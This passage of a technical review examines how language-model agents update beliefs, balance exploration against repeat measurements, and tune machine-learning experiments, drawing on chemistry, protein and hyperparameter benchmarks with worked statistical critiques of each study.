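If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 5, the errors alone produce an M of −25 ÷ 425, or about −0.06. That is as large as many of the effects He and colleagues reported, but in the other direction, and they did not correct for it. Because independent errors push M downward, these errors can't explain positive scores and may have hidden some of the clinging.

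Akke and colleagues remove the bias by using the reading from one round earlier:

corrected M = covariance(change after round t, reading in round t − 1) ÷ covariance(reading in round t, reading in round t − 1)

The judge's error in round t affects both the measured starting belief and the measured change that follows, which creates a false link between them. The reading from round t − 1 has a separate error that affects neither, so any relation between that reading and the later change must come from the beliefs themselves.

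They checked the correction on 300 simulated campaigns by a perfectly rational agent, with artificial errors added to its beliefs. The uncorrected M was −0.035, which would have counted as overreaction. The corrected M was +0.002, with a 95% interval that included zero.

The correction assumes that the judge's errors in different rounds are unrelated. If the judge repeated part of its error from one round to the next, some of the spurious negative slope would remain.

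### Overreaction in every model

With the correction in place, all five models overreacted on all six datasets and in all three versions of the prompt, including the one that hid the chemistry completely. Action beliefs gave the same result as stated beliefs, so exaggerated language in the reasoning text can't be the cause.

Akke and colleagues confirmed this with a second test, from the economists Augenblick and Rabin, which compares how much an agent's beliefs move with how much certainty it gains. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For a rational agent, expected movement equals the expected drop in uncertainty. In the X-Phos example, uncertainty falls from 0.48 to 0.40 on average, so both are 0.08. An agent whose belief swings from 30% to 70% and back has moved a lot but gained no certainty.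 In every round, the language models' beliefs moved more than their gain in certainty justified.

The first batch of results changed the model's beliefs the most, about three times as much as a typical later batch. Akke and colleagues take this to mean that the first data overwrite most of the model's beliefs from training.

This is the reverse of what He and colleagues found, but the two studies are compatible. Models drift toward their first view when they reason without new data, and they give too much weight to a few measurements when they receive them. The result is also an average over many ingredients, which can hide a single ingredient that a model keeps favoring. GPT-5.4, for example, kept favoring the well-known ligand X-Phos in the direct arylation campaigns.

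Akke and colleagues point out that an agent can satisfy the martingale property and still optimize poorly, or violate it and optimize well, so failing a test of the property does not prove that the agent searches badly.

### Choices that stay near the known candidates

The choices themselves show what the models do with these beliefs. Akke and colleagues fitted one formula to the picks of every language model and every statistical method:

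P(candidate) ∝ exp(V × prediction + U × uncertainty)

The prediction and the uncertainty came from the same Gaussian process for every method. V measures how strongly a method favors candidates with good predicted results, and U measures how strongly it favors candidates with uncertain results. U is similar to the uncertainty weight φ in the formula that other researchers fitted to bandit players' choices.

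For the reasoning models with full chemical names, U was about −3, which means that given two candidates with the same prediction, a model was about one-twentieth as likely to pick the one whose uncertainty was a standard deviation higher. All the statistical methods that use a surrogate had a higher U, including the greedy one, which uses only predictions. Models that answered without reasoning were at or below the level of directed evolution, a method that takes the best candidate so far and changes one ingredient at random.

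The models' picks also resembled candidates already listed in the prompt, a pattern Akke and colleagues call context-stickiness. They define a proposal's novelty as the share of its ingredients that differ from the closest candidate already tested, and they score it by subtracting the novelty of a random choice. The upper confidence bound rule scored about −0.15, the greedy statistical method about −0.25 and the reasoning models about −0.30. In a reaction with five ingredients, a score of −0.30 means a proposal changes 1.5 fewer ingredients than a random choice would. Letting a model reason made its picks cluster more tightly.

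The models exploited by staying close to good candidates, yet 92% of their reasoning texts mentioned exploration. In the first five rounds, the average text contained about seven clear hypotheses, of which roughly 45% were for exploiting a known good option, 40% for exploring and 15% for avoiding something. The models also acted on their exploratory hypotheses, 94% of which included at least one option that appeared in the batch.

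To measure what the plans achieved, a judge scored each text for its intention to explore, from 0 to 1. Akke and colleagues compared this score with three properties of the batch:

- novelty, as defined above
- rarity, meaning how seldom earlier tests had used the chosen ingredients
- coverage gain, meaning how many options the batch used for the first time

The analysis adjusted for the round, because exploring is easier at the start of a campaign. The reasoning models' stated intention to explore did not correlate with the novelty or rarity of the candidates they chose, and correlated only weakly with coverage gain.

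For example, the model could take its best recipe and swap in an untried ligand. This is exploration, as stated in the model's text, but the new candidate differs from a tested one in only one ingredient. A chemist might defend the choice because the result is easy to interpret. However, this approach shares the weaknesses of the traditional method of changing one variable at a time.

Akke and colleagues conclude that the models lack the ability to explore well, not the inclination. In support, they report that adding a sentence to the prompt telling the models to consider every candidate and think about reducing uncertainty barely changed novelty and rarity, and raised U slightly. They tried only one wording, so a better instruction might do more.

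Access to the statistical tool helped more. The tool could rank candidates by expected improvement, by upper confidence bound or by prediction alone. Access to it closed about half of the gap in U between the reasoning models and the statistical methods that seek uncertainty, and all three correlations between intention and exploration became positive. But the agents still explored less than the upper confidence bound rule did, even though they could use it, so they were overriding or narrowing its rankings. Their novelty was about the same as that of the greedy statistical method.

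### Removing the history from the prompt

If the list of tested candidates draws the models toward those candidates, removing the list should stop this. Akke and colleagues removed it from the prompt for the agents that had the statistical tool. The tool still trained on every result, so these agents could learn from the campaign, but only through the tool's rankings.

The agents then favored uncertain candidates about as much as Thompson sampling does, and their picks matched their stated intentions more closely. The same kind of remedy, splitting the budget into separate short runs, had improved GPT-5's results in the search games with traps.

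When Akke and colleagues removed the history, they also switched off the tool's filter, which lets the agent restrict the rankings to certain ingredients. They did this because agents without a history applied the same restrictions round after round. To separate the effects, they ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with each change alone. Removing the history produced nearly the whole gain, and switching off the filter did almost nothing.

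Novelty rose by only about 0.05 for agents that had started about 0.30 below random choice, which left them near the greedy statistical method and well short of the upper confidence bound rule. The final scores did not change measurably. On the benchmark's scale, where the best statistical model scores 1, the change was between −0.06 and +0.02 with full names and between −0.02 and +0.05 with the chemistry hidden. Removing the history may help on problems that need a wide search and hurt on those where a local search works better, but seven datasets are too few to tell.

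The experiment shows that the list in the prompt causes part of the clustering. It is weaker evidence that the models can explore well without the list, because an agent that can't see what it has tested depends on the tool's suggestions. Some of the added exploration therefore comes from the tool.

### Entropy and the opposite conclusion

A year earlier, MacKnight and colleagues had reported that language models explore more than Bayesian optimization. They measured exploration by Shannon entropy, which is low when the picks concentrate on a few options and high when they spread evenly:

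entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of picks that went to each option. If an agent uses the same ligand in all ten tests, p is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the entropy is 0 bits. If it splits the tests among four ligands as 3, 3, 2 and 2, the entropy is 2 × (0.3 × 1.737) + 2 × (0.2 × 2.322), or about 1.97 bits. An even split would give 2 bits, the maximum for four ligands.

MacKnight and colleagues divide each ingredient's entropy by its maximum, so the example becomes 0.985, and average over the ingredients. This gives each campaign of 20 tests one number between 0 and 1. On most of their six reaction datasets, the language models had higher entropy than the Bayesian methods, and this held for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. MacKnight and colleagues infer that chemical knowledge lets the models sample broadly and still find good conditions.

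Entropy depends only on how often each option appears, not on how the options combine or how far each new candidate is from earlier ones. For example, a reaction with five ingredients and four options for each has 1,024 combinations. An agent could start with any of them and change one ingredient per test, cycling through the ingredients and moving to the next option each time. After 20 tests it would have used every option exactly five times, so its entropy would be 1, the highest possible. Yet each test after the first would differ from the previous one in only one ingredient, the smallest possible change. A random untested combination would have less than a 15% chance of being that close to at least one of the first ten tests.

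A language model could therefore vary its ingredients more than a Bayesian optimizer does while staying close to the candidates in its prompt. Both findings would then correctly describe the same behavior.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. Coverage gain, like entropy, is calculated one ingredient at a time, and Akke and colleagues found that the reasoning models covered less of the search space than directed evolution did. The Bayesian methods in the two studies also behaved differently. MacKnight and colleagues started each Bayesian campaign from a single random test. On reductive amination, the three versions that used no chemical descriptors finished at a median of 73% to 76%, while random picks reached 99%. A search that does so much worse than chance has probably settled too early, and another method could easily explore more. Akke and colleagues instead compared their models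 with optimizers that deliberately favor uncertain candidates, including an upper confidence bound rule with κ set to 2.

Applying both measures to the same campaigns would decide the question, and both groups' published records make this possible. If the language models have higher entropy and lower novelty than the Bayesian methods in both sets of campaigns, then they vary their ingredients widely but in small steps, and both studies are right. If their entropy is higher only than that of the general-purpose package, the claim that language models explore more reflects the weakness of that package. A new comparison would also need the same batch size for every method, since the two studies used different batch sizes.

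## Repeating a measurement or trying something new

In a replay benchmark, repeating an experiment returns the same number, so the repeat wastes a test. A real assay gives a slightly different number each time, so a high reading may come from a good candidate or from a lucky measurement. A second reading helps to tell which, but it uses a test that could have gone to an untried candidate.

### What a repeat buys

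Suppose two protein variants have true values of 7.6 and 7.9, and the noise has a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value. That is about 0.55 for the first variant and 0.58 for the second, so the difference between one reading of each has a standard deviation of √(0.55² + 0.58²), or 0.80. The true difference is only 0.3, or 0.375 standard deviations, so if the noise is normally distributed, the worse variant looks better about 35% of the time.

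Averaging n readings divides the noise by √n.

| Readings of each variant | Slots used | Chance of ranking the two wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 35% |
| 2 | 4 | 30% |
| 4 | 8 | 23% |
| 20 | 40 | 5% |

Taking four readings of each variant instead of one uses six more slots and lowers the risk of ranking them wrongly by 12 or 13 percentage points. A wrong ranking loses 0.3 points, so the six slots gain about 0.04 points on average. Testing six new variants instead would gain as much if it gave a 4% chance of finding and recognizing one that is a point better.

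Repeats are most useful for the top candidates, because luck tends to inflate the highest readings. If an agent measures 20 variants once each, and all are truly worth 7.0, the highest reading will average about 7.95. This inflation grows with the number of candidates the agent tries.

### The Wellocate campaigns

In *Explore or Confirm?*, published in October 2026, Abdul Karim and Matt Keon measured how language models choose between repeating a measurement and trying something new. They built a simulated campaign, Wellocate, which knows every candidate's true value and returns it with noise. The noise level, 7.3%, is the counting error √(1/557 + 1/285) from a real experiment on the protein GB1, which counted about 557 DNA reads per variant before a selection step and 285 after.

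A candidate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20, so there are 160,000 candidates. A campaign has 15 rounds of four slots. The agent's score is the true value of the one candidate it names at the end. Only the top 7% of candidates work. The software rejects orders for any other candidate, and the agent then picks a replacement. After three failed replacements in a row, the agent loses the slot. About 15% of valid orders fail at random and still use their slot.

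The campaigns ran on three landscapes, tables that give every candidate its value. The software generated one from random numbers. The other two hold published measurements of the proteins GB1 and PhoQ, with random letters in place of the amino-acid names. The scrambling was necessary because Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best GB1 variant in its first round in 11 of 20 campaigns when it saw the real names. The best candidate on each landscape has a value of 8.76.

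Five models played as minimal agents. Each round they received one prompt with the task and the full history, and they had no tools or other memory. Three answered without reasoning, and the other two, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used the minimum reasoning setting. Karim and Keon compared them with three scripted rules:

- The guessing rule tries one-letter changes to its best candidate without knowing which will work, and repeats its best a fixed number of times per round.
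- The model-guided rule estimates how much each letter adds at each position and orders the candidates with the best predictions. It repeats one leader per round and spends the last three rounds repeating its top four.
- The informed rule plays like the guessing rule but knows which candidates work, an advantage the models lacked.

They divided each agent's shortfall into two parts:

exploration loss = best value in the landscape − best true value among the candidates measured

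selection loss = best true value among the candidates measured − true value of the final pick

If the best candidate an agent measured has a true value of 8.1 and the agent chooses one with a true value of 7.7, its exploration loss is 0.66 and its selection loss is 0.4. Exploration loss comes from not testing the good candidates, and selection loss comes from not recognizing them after testing them.

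### Too many repeats, and too few

On the generated landscape, every model finished below the guessing rule.

| Generated landscape | Slots spent on repeats | Exploration loss | Selection loss | Final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 |
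| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 |

The three heavy repeaters nearly always named the best candidate they had measured, or one close to it, but they had measured too few candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the guessing rule but then chose badly. In 78% of its campaigns, it had measured its final pick only once, compared with 2% for the rule.

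The gaps on this landscape are modest. Campaigns started from a candidate with a value of 6.87, and the guessing rule covered 53% of the distance to the best candidate, while the models covered 40% to 47%. Karim and Keon chose the guessing rule's number of repeats after seeing which worked best. With no repeats, it reached only 7.71, in the middle of the models' scores. But the model-guided rule reached 7.93, and its result hardly depended on its number of repeats, so that tuning doesn't explain the models' shortfall.

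The differences were much larger on the real proteins.

| | GB1, repeats | GB1, final pick | PhoQ, repeats | PhoQ, final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 1.12 | 64% | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96% | 0.84 | 90% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63% | 4.78 | 63% | 1.89 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 6.36 | 24% | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 4.90 | 15% | 1.72 |
| Guessing rule | 1% | 6.09 | 1% | 2.05 |

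DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of 2.4 different GB1 candidates in 60 slots, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tested 3.9. GPT-6.1 Sol finished slightly above the guessing rule, but it named the same candidate in 12 of its 30 campaigns. When Karim and Keon counted that candidate once, the 95% interval for the model's lead included zero. When they ran the rule on the same random noise as the model, the two were about level.

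The best scripted rule used about a quarter of its slots for repeats on the generated landscape and almost none on the proteins, because the best candidates are closer together on the generated landscape. The ten best there lie within 0.32 noise standard deviations of the top, compared with 2.95 on GB1 and 6.80 on PhoQ, so a single reading rarely misorders the leading proteins. Repeats began to help on PhoQ when the noise was about four times its real level, and on GB1 at about eight times. GPT-6.1 Sol adjusted in the right direction, from 44% repeats on the generated landscape to 19% on GB1, but DeepSeek V3.1 went from 91% to 96%.

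### Why the models repeat

Noise explains only part of the heavy repeating. When Karim and Keon made every reading exact without telling the models, Opus 4.7 used 51% of its slots for repeats, Gemini 2.5 Flash 82% and DeepSeek V3.1 90%, averaged over five versions of the prompt. In a separate one-round test whose prompt stated that readings were exact, the shares were 24%, 45% and 56%, respectively. When the prompt stated that readings were noisy, they rose to 62%, 95% and 94%. The models therefore respond to noise, but they also repeat exact readings, which they should not do at all.

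Karim and Keon then gave three kinds of help on the generated landscape to the three models that repeated measurements heavily. One was a ledger listing each candidate's number of readings, average and standard error. A similar table had fixed GPT-4's failures in the bandit problems, but the ledger changed the share of repeats by less than five points, and for Opus 4.7 the share went up. Another was a note explaining how the landscape works, which also changed the share by less than five points.

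The third aid, a list called the Menu, cut repeats by 18 to 31 points, much more than the first two. It showed ten untried candidates, each one letter away from one of the agent's three best. On the generated landscape, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 then found better candidates but were worse at picking among them, and the two effects nearly cancelled. On GB1, where a single reading is usually enough, both models' final picks improved by more than three points.

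Karim and Keon conclude that these models run out of new candidates worth trying. That fits the models' habit of staying near known candidates, which JafariRaviz and colleagues also saw in their hidden-curve game. But the Menu also ranks its candidates, using a simple statistical model fitted to the agent's readings, so some of the gain on GB1 may come from the ranking rather than from the names alone.

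The software rejected 72% of the models' new names and 74% of the guessing rule's, so poor guessing doesn't explain the models' repeats either. The rule kept guessing through an average of 83 rejections per campaign, while the models received only 17. When rejections no longer used up a slot, the models still used at least 75% of their slots on repeats, so they weren't only avoiding the risk of losing one.

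With reasoning raised to medium effort, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated measurements 7 to 12 points less often and tried four to seven more candidates, but their final picks scored 0.10 to 0.26 lower. The best candidates they measured were also worse than those they found with less reasoning.

The obvious remedy for Gemini 3.1 Pro is to measure its top candidates again before choosing. Karim and Keon reconstructed its campaigns from the logs, replaced the last four orders with repeats of its top three candidates, and used a fixed rule to pick the winner. This recovered about 23% of its selection loss, and using the last two rounds for repeats recovered 27%. The gain may be small because, in the worked example, a second reading of each variant lowers the risk of a wrong ranking only from 35% to 30%. The model also ended its campaigns with dozens of candidates it had measured once, far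 more than four orders could check.

Repeating few measurements doesn't always lead to a poor pick. Karim and Keon trained a small program by reinforcement learning on other generated landscapes. On the campaigns given to the language models, it spent about 10% of its slots on repeats and reached 7.87, ahead of all five models. On scrambled GB1, it did 1.69 worse than GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Older rules for when to repeat

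Statisticians studied this choice before language models could make it. Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Replication or exploration?*, considered noisy computer simulations and asked whether the next run should use an old setting or a new one. They wanted a Gaussian process that is accurate everywhere, so they calculated how much each possible run would reduce its average uncertainty. For a new setting x, the formula has this form:

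gain(x) = A(x) ÷ (v(x) + r(x))

A(x) measures how informative x is about the rest of the space, v(x) is the surrogate's variance at x, and r(x) is the variance of the noise there. If no new setting offers a larger gain than the best repeat, the next run should be a repeat. Noise at untried settings makes them less informative, which favors repeating. The method also looks several runs ahead, because the search can later repeat a new setting it tries now. In one example, the best plan was three repeats followed by a new setting.

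Dai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Bayesian Optimization for Replicable Experimental Design*, looked for the best candidate instead. Their method picks a candidate by Thompson sampling and then sets its number of readings:

readings = noise variance of the candidate ÷ R², rounded up

The constant R² depends on the batch size. With 16 slots, it is a third of the largest noise variance, so the noisiest candidate gets three readings. With 100 slots, that candidate gets nine. With four slots, the size of a Wellocate round, the same formula gives each candidate one reading. During the first half of a campaign, no candidate may take more than half the batch, because repeat readings of a poor candidate are wasted.

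A drug screen can also repeat disappointing measurements. In *Batched Bayesian Optimization for Drug Design in Noisy Environments*, Bellamy, Abdel Rehim and colleagues (2022) retested a molecule when the surrogate model predicted a hit but the measurement fell short. If noise hides 40% of the hits, one retest of each missed hit raises the share a screen can identify from 60% to 84%. Compared with not retesting, this policy found fewer hits when there was no added noise, and more as the noise and the length of the campaign grew. Retesting made no difference on two datasets from the public database PubChem, because new molecules were still yielding hits at the end.

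All three methods decide when to repeat a measurement based on the noise or on what the search has already found. Wellocate's scripted rules repeat measurements on a fixed schedule, and Karim and Keon acknowledge that a rule that adapts to the data would be a stronger baseline. The models therefore probably trail a good statistical method by more than the tables suggest.

### Agents with tools

Wellocate tests a model that has only a prompt and a history, whereas in a laboratory the same model might also have code, a surrogate and software that schedules repeats. The simulation also differs from a laboratory in three ways that could make repeats more valuable in practice. A repeat takes one slot, the same as a new variant, which a laboratory would first have to make. There is no drift between plates, which repeats can detect. The goal is to find one winner, while many laboratories want a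 shortlist. Karim and Keon therefore warn that an agent that repeats more than the scripted rules do in the simulation may not be repeating too much in a real laboratory. These differences might justify a repeat share of 40%, but hardly a campaign that tests 2.4 candidates in 60 slots.

Some more complete systems schedule repeats themselves. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that searches using one noisy training run per candidate. When the search stops, a separate audit reruns the winner with fresh random seeds and checks that its gain exceeds the noise. This audit can reject a candidate that won by chance, but it can't recover a better one that the search passed over after an unlucky run. In the code-writing loop of *Large Discovery Models* (2026), repeated runs of a restored reference version showed noise of 0.0003 to 0.0005 bits per byte, so any smaller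 gain could be chance. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) gives the same reasons to repeat a measurement: to estimate noise, check reproducibility and confirm an apparent best result.

Few benchmarks let a full agent choose between repeating a measurement and trying something new. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) tested coding agents such as Claude Code in six campaigns based on published laboratory data, but its rules don't allow a design to be measured twice. The best configuration passed 72% of its trials.

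*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this choice. Its agents had to find which variables directly affect a noisy outcome, and they paid for every sample. With each purchase, an agent could either test one variable more precisely or test another for the first time. In the version with linear effects, 94% of the errors whose cause the researchers could identify came from how the agent designed the comparison, not from how it read the result. In 80% of the episodes with stored observational data, the agent already had enough data to identify the right variables but never ran the calculation. Basic statistical tools improved results substantially for several model families, while advanced tools added little for models that lacked the basic skills.

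## Machine-learning experiments run by agents

Most of the campaigns described so far drew their results from a table or a simulation. Machine learning lets researchers test agents on real experiments without a laboratory. Nobody knows the result of training a neural network beforehand, and it varies from run to run, but a program can start, measure and record each run unaided. When runs are short, a research group can give ten methods the same budget and repeat the whole comparison.

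Machine learning is also a field where both language models and conventional optimizers have a good chance of doing well. Language models were trained on a great deal of machine-learning code, so their prior knowledge should be strong, and computer scientists developed optimizers such as TPE for hyperparameter tuning.

### Autoresearch

The best-known setup is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. An agent improves the code that trains a small language model of about 50 million parameters. Karpathy explained in an announcement, reposted in Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, that the human edits only the prompt, while the agent edits about 630 lines of training code.

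Each run lasts five minutes. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. If an edit lowers the score, it stays in the code. Otherwise, the software restores the previous version. Because the time is fixed, an edit can lower the score either by speeding up training or by helping the model learn more from each example.

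This is a greedy search, so it never keeps a change that worsens the score, even if a second change would then make the score better than before.

### Fourteen settings and 24 hours

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) used autoresearch to compare agents with classical optimizers. A program extracted 14 settings from the training code, such as network depth, batch size and several learning rates, and the team set a range for each. Every method had 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor (GPU) and ran three times with different random seeds. Each started from Karpathy's default settings, which score about 0.991.

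One agent could only choose values for the 14 settings, while another rewrote the training code freely, as in the original autoresearch. The main model was Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, with reasoning switched off. The classical methods included SMAC, a form of Bayesian optimization that uses a set of decision trees as its surrogate model.

| Method | Best score, mean ± standard deviation | Runs that ran out of memory |
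|---|---|---|
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent, 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
| Agent, editing code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Agent, editing code, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| Agent, editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |

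(The best score overall, 0.9739, came from Centaur, a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model.)

The agent confined to the 14 settings improved on the default by only about 0.0006, while TPE gained 0.0142 and random search 0.0037. It also changed the settings little from one run to the next. With every setting's range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its consecutive runs were 0.057 apart on average, compared with 0.413 for TPE. Akke and colleagues measured the same habit of staying near known candidates in chemistry and biology. Ferreira and colleagues report no results for Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro under this restriction, so the failure may be specific to smaller models that answer without reasoning.

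Editing code suited the agents better, and Opus 4.6 came within 0.0002 of TPE. Ferreira and colleagues write that it still falls short, but three seeds can't show that. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(0.0027² ÷ 3 + 0.0019² ÷ 3) ≈ 0.0019

which is about ten times the difference itself. The data fit an agent that is 0.005 better than TPE about as well as one that is 0.005 worse. If the true difference were 0.0002, each method would need about a thousand 24-hour campaigns to establish it. The Qwen agent's larger shortfall of 0.0046 is also within the range of chance, at 1.6 standard errors. The confined agent's shortfall is about 12 standard errors, so that one is real.

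### What the memory failures explain

A run fails when the network it trains needs more memory than the GPU has, for instance because the network is too deep. Ferreira and colleagues gave every failed run a score of 100, far worse than any real result, so that the optimizers would learn to avoid such settings. TPE and CMA-ES learned to do so. LLAMBO, which uses a language model as its surrogate, failed in 48% of its runs, not much less often than random search, although its prompts included the failures. A second version of LLAMBO, from a software library, failed in 61%, but it does not pass failed runs to the surrogate.

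Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding failures mattered more than searching widely. Their table supports this only in part. A failed run crashes in under 30 seconds, at most a tenth of the time a normal run takes. Random search still completed about 250 runs in 24 hours, compared with about 280 for TPE. SMAC nearly matched TPE despite failing in 36% of its runs, and the confined agent came last although it almost never failed.

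The failure rate is probably more useful as a symptom of poor search. A method that keeps proposing settings that crash isn't learning from its results, and there is little reason to think it chooses its other runs any better. For agents that edit code, the failure rate also reflects programming skill. The rate was 19% with a tiny version of Qwen and 5% with Opus 4.6.

### Ten thousand experiments

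Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, drew a more favorable conclusion from a much larger campaign. Two agents, one running Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro, carried out 10,469 experiments in 27 days on recognizing collisions in dashcam videos. Each experiment combined a backbone (a pretrained network that turns video frames into features), an encoder that reads the features in order, a loss function and training settings. The discrete choices alone allowed 108,000 combinations.

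Li claims that the agents beat random search and TPE by finding better architectures (combinations of networks), not only by tuning numbers. The table shows the comparison behind this claim, scored by average precision, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Best after 50 experiments | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Random order, from the agents' own experiments | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
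| TPE, from the agents' own experiments | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| Random search, newly trained | 0.965 | 0.975 | not run |

In the second and third rows, random choice and TPE only picked from 3,003 experiments that the agents had already run, and both did slightly better than the agents. As Li points out, this doesn't make them better searchers, because their pool contained the agents' best late ideas from the start. Nobody ran TPE on the full space, so the claim that the agents beat it is untested.

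The newly trained random search is the only independent baseline. It covered 172 configurations and trailed the agents by 0.02 after 50 experiments. But the agents had a large head start, because Li counted their experiments from the last bug fix, when they had already run more than 7,000 others and settled on the winning backbone. The scores in this comparison also can't be the same measurement as the study's main result, since Li gives 0.9245 as the best average precision of the whole campaign.

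The bugs matter more than the baselines. The software evaluated 8,730 experiments on contaminated test data. (Some of Li's counts overlap, since these and the 3,003 clean experiments add up to more than the total.) It also ignored the agents' choices of loss function and of how to pool features over time, so for weeks the agents varied options that had no effect. A fourth bug made the evaluation process videos differently from training. People found and fixed all four bugs within three days, and as they did, the best score rose from 0.8478 to 0.9245. Li acknowledges that most of the improvement over the full campaign came from these repairs. The agents fixed crashed runs on the first try 52 times out of 64, but the ignored settings produced no error messages.

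Li's evidence for architecture search is an analysis of variance, which separates the variation in scores between architectures from the variation within them. Architecture explained 94% of the variance in 838 experiments, but 50% when Li drew ten experiments from each architecture so that all architectures counted equally.

Even the 94% reflects the task more than the agents, because most of it comes from one choice among six backbones. V-JEPA 2, pretrained on video, did far better than networks pretrained on still images, as one might expect for collisions. Among experiments that used V-JEPA 2, the encoder explained only 3.5% of the variance. The best results of the newly trained random search also all used V-JEPA 2, so finding it took no special skill.

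The agents didn't keep exploring on their own. Their configurations became much less varied once they settled on V-JEPA 2. Variety recovered because their prompts required them to spend part of the budget on something different.

### Five tries per task

Ferreira and colleagues gave each method about 300 runs on one task, while *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used five runs on each of 30 tasks. Each task uses the published code of a research project, in fields from image recognition to reinforcement learning. The benchmark first runs a baseline configuration. Then, five times in a row, the agent reads the settings, scores and logs so far and proposes new settings. To save computing time, each run gets about a tenth of the project's original training budget.

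The score for a task is

score = (final result − baseline) ÷ (published result − baseline)

with a floor of −1 and a ceiling of 1. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the agent matched the published result.

| Method | Average score | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 60% |
| A variant of BOHB | 0.018 | 46% |
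| Random search | −0.034 | 49% |
| TPE | −0.113 | 40% |

BOHB combines Bayesian optimization with a rule that stops weak runs early. None of the classical methods did much better than the unmodified baseline.

Two features of the design favor the agents. First, TPE works by sorting past results into good and bad groups, and six results give it very little to sort. Second, the design scores each method on its fifth run, even if an earlier run was better, so random search gets the score of one random configuration instead of the best of five. An agent can end close to its best settings, whereas a standard optimizer may well use its last run to explore. Scoring the best run would be fairer to the optimizers and closer to practice, since researchers keep their best configuration.

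The agents also read logs and task descriptions that the optimizers can't use. A chemist or engineer choosing between the two would want the agent to have that advantage, but it means the comparison doesn't measure search skill alone.

When Huai and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B only the baseline and hid the results of the five runs, its average score fell from 0.148 to 0.052, with losses in all seven research areas. About two-thirds of its improvement therefore depended on feedback rather than on prior knowledge alone.

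The different budgets probably explain most of the disagreement between this benchmark and the 24-hour comparison. Knowing that a learning rate is ten times too high helps a lot in the first five runs, but an optimizer with 300 runs can discover this by trial. Testing the same methods on the same tasks with 5, 20, 100 and 300 runs would show at how many runs the leading method changes.

### Greedy search, trees and evolution

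Keeping only the best version, as autoresearch does, is one of several ways to search over programs. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) separated two parts of an agent that runs such a search. The search policy decides which earlier program to work on next, and the operators are the prompts the language model uses to draft, repair or improve a program.

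Toledo and colleagues compared three search policies. Greedy search always continues from the best program. Monte Carlo tree search uses a version of the upper confidence bound rule and sometimes returns to a weaker program that it has tried less often. Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs and combines them. They tested the policies on 22 competitions from MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, where an agent earns a medal if its entry would have ranked high enough among the human entries. Each agent had 24 hours per competition.

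The more elaborate policies helped little when paired with the operators of an existing agent called AIDE. Better operators helped more, and the best pairing of policy and operators raised the medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7%. One change was to the agent's memory. AIDE puts a summary of all previous designs into the prompt for each new one, while the new operators include only programs that grew from the same parent, partly to stop the model from repeating itself. Akke and colleagues later saw a similar effect when they removed the list of tested candidates from their agents' prompts.

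Toledo and colleagues also found that the agents often failed to submit their best program. An agent picks its final entry by validation score, which it computes on data set aside from training. Choosing by the true test score instead would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, as much as or more than the improvement from better operators and policies. They called this overfitting, but *AIRA2* (2026), which describes the agent's successor, attributes it to noisy evaluation. If so, this is another case of selecting a result that scored well by chance, and consistent measurement would help more than a different search policy.

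Scores on the benchmark have risen considerably since then. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 76.0% of all 75 competitions, from a single run with 48 hours for each competition. Newer language models and longer time budgets account for an unknown part of such gains, so medal rates from different papers are weak evidence about search policies.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 research tasks. All six used the same language model, GPT-5.4, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run, so they differed only in how they decided what to try. Autoresearch's greedy search improved on the starting code by an average of 0.192, on a scale where 1 is the distance between the worst and best possible scores. The most elaborate agent, a tree search with four stages and a written journal, averaged 0.193. An agent that uses Monte Carlo tree search came joint last,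 averaging 0.132.

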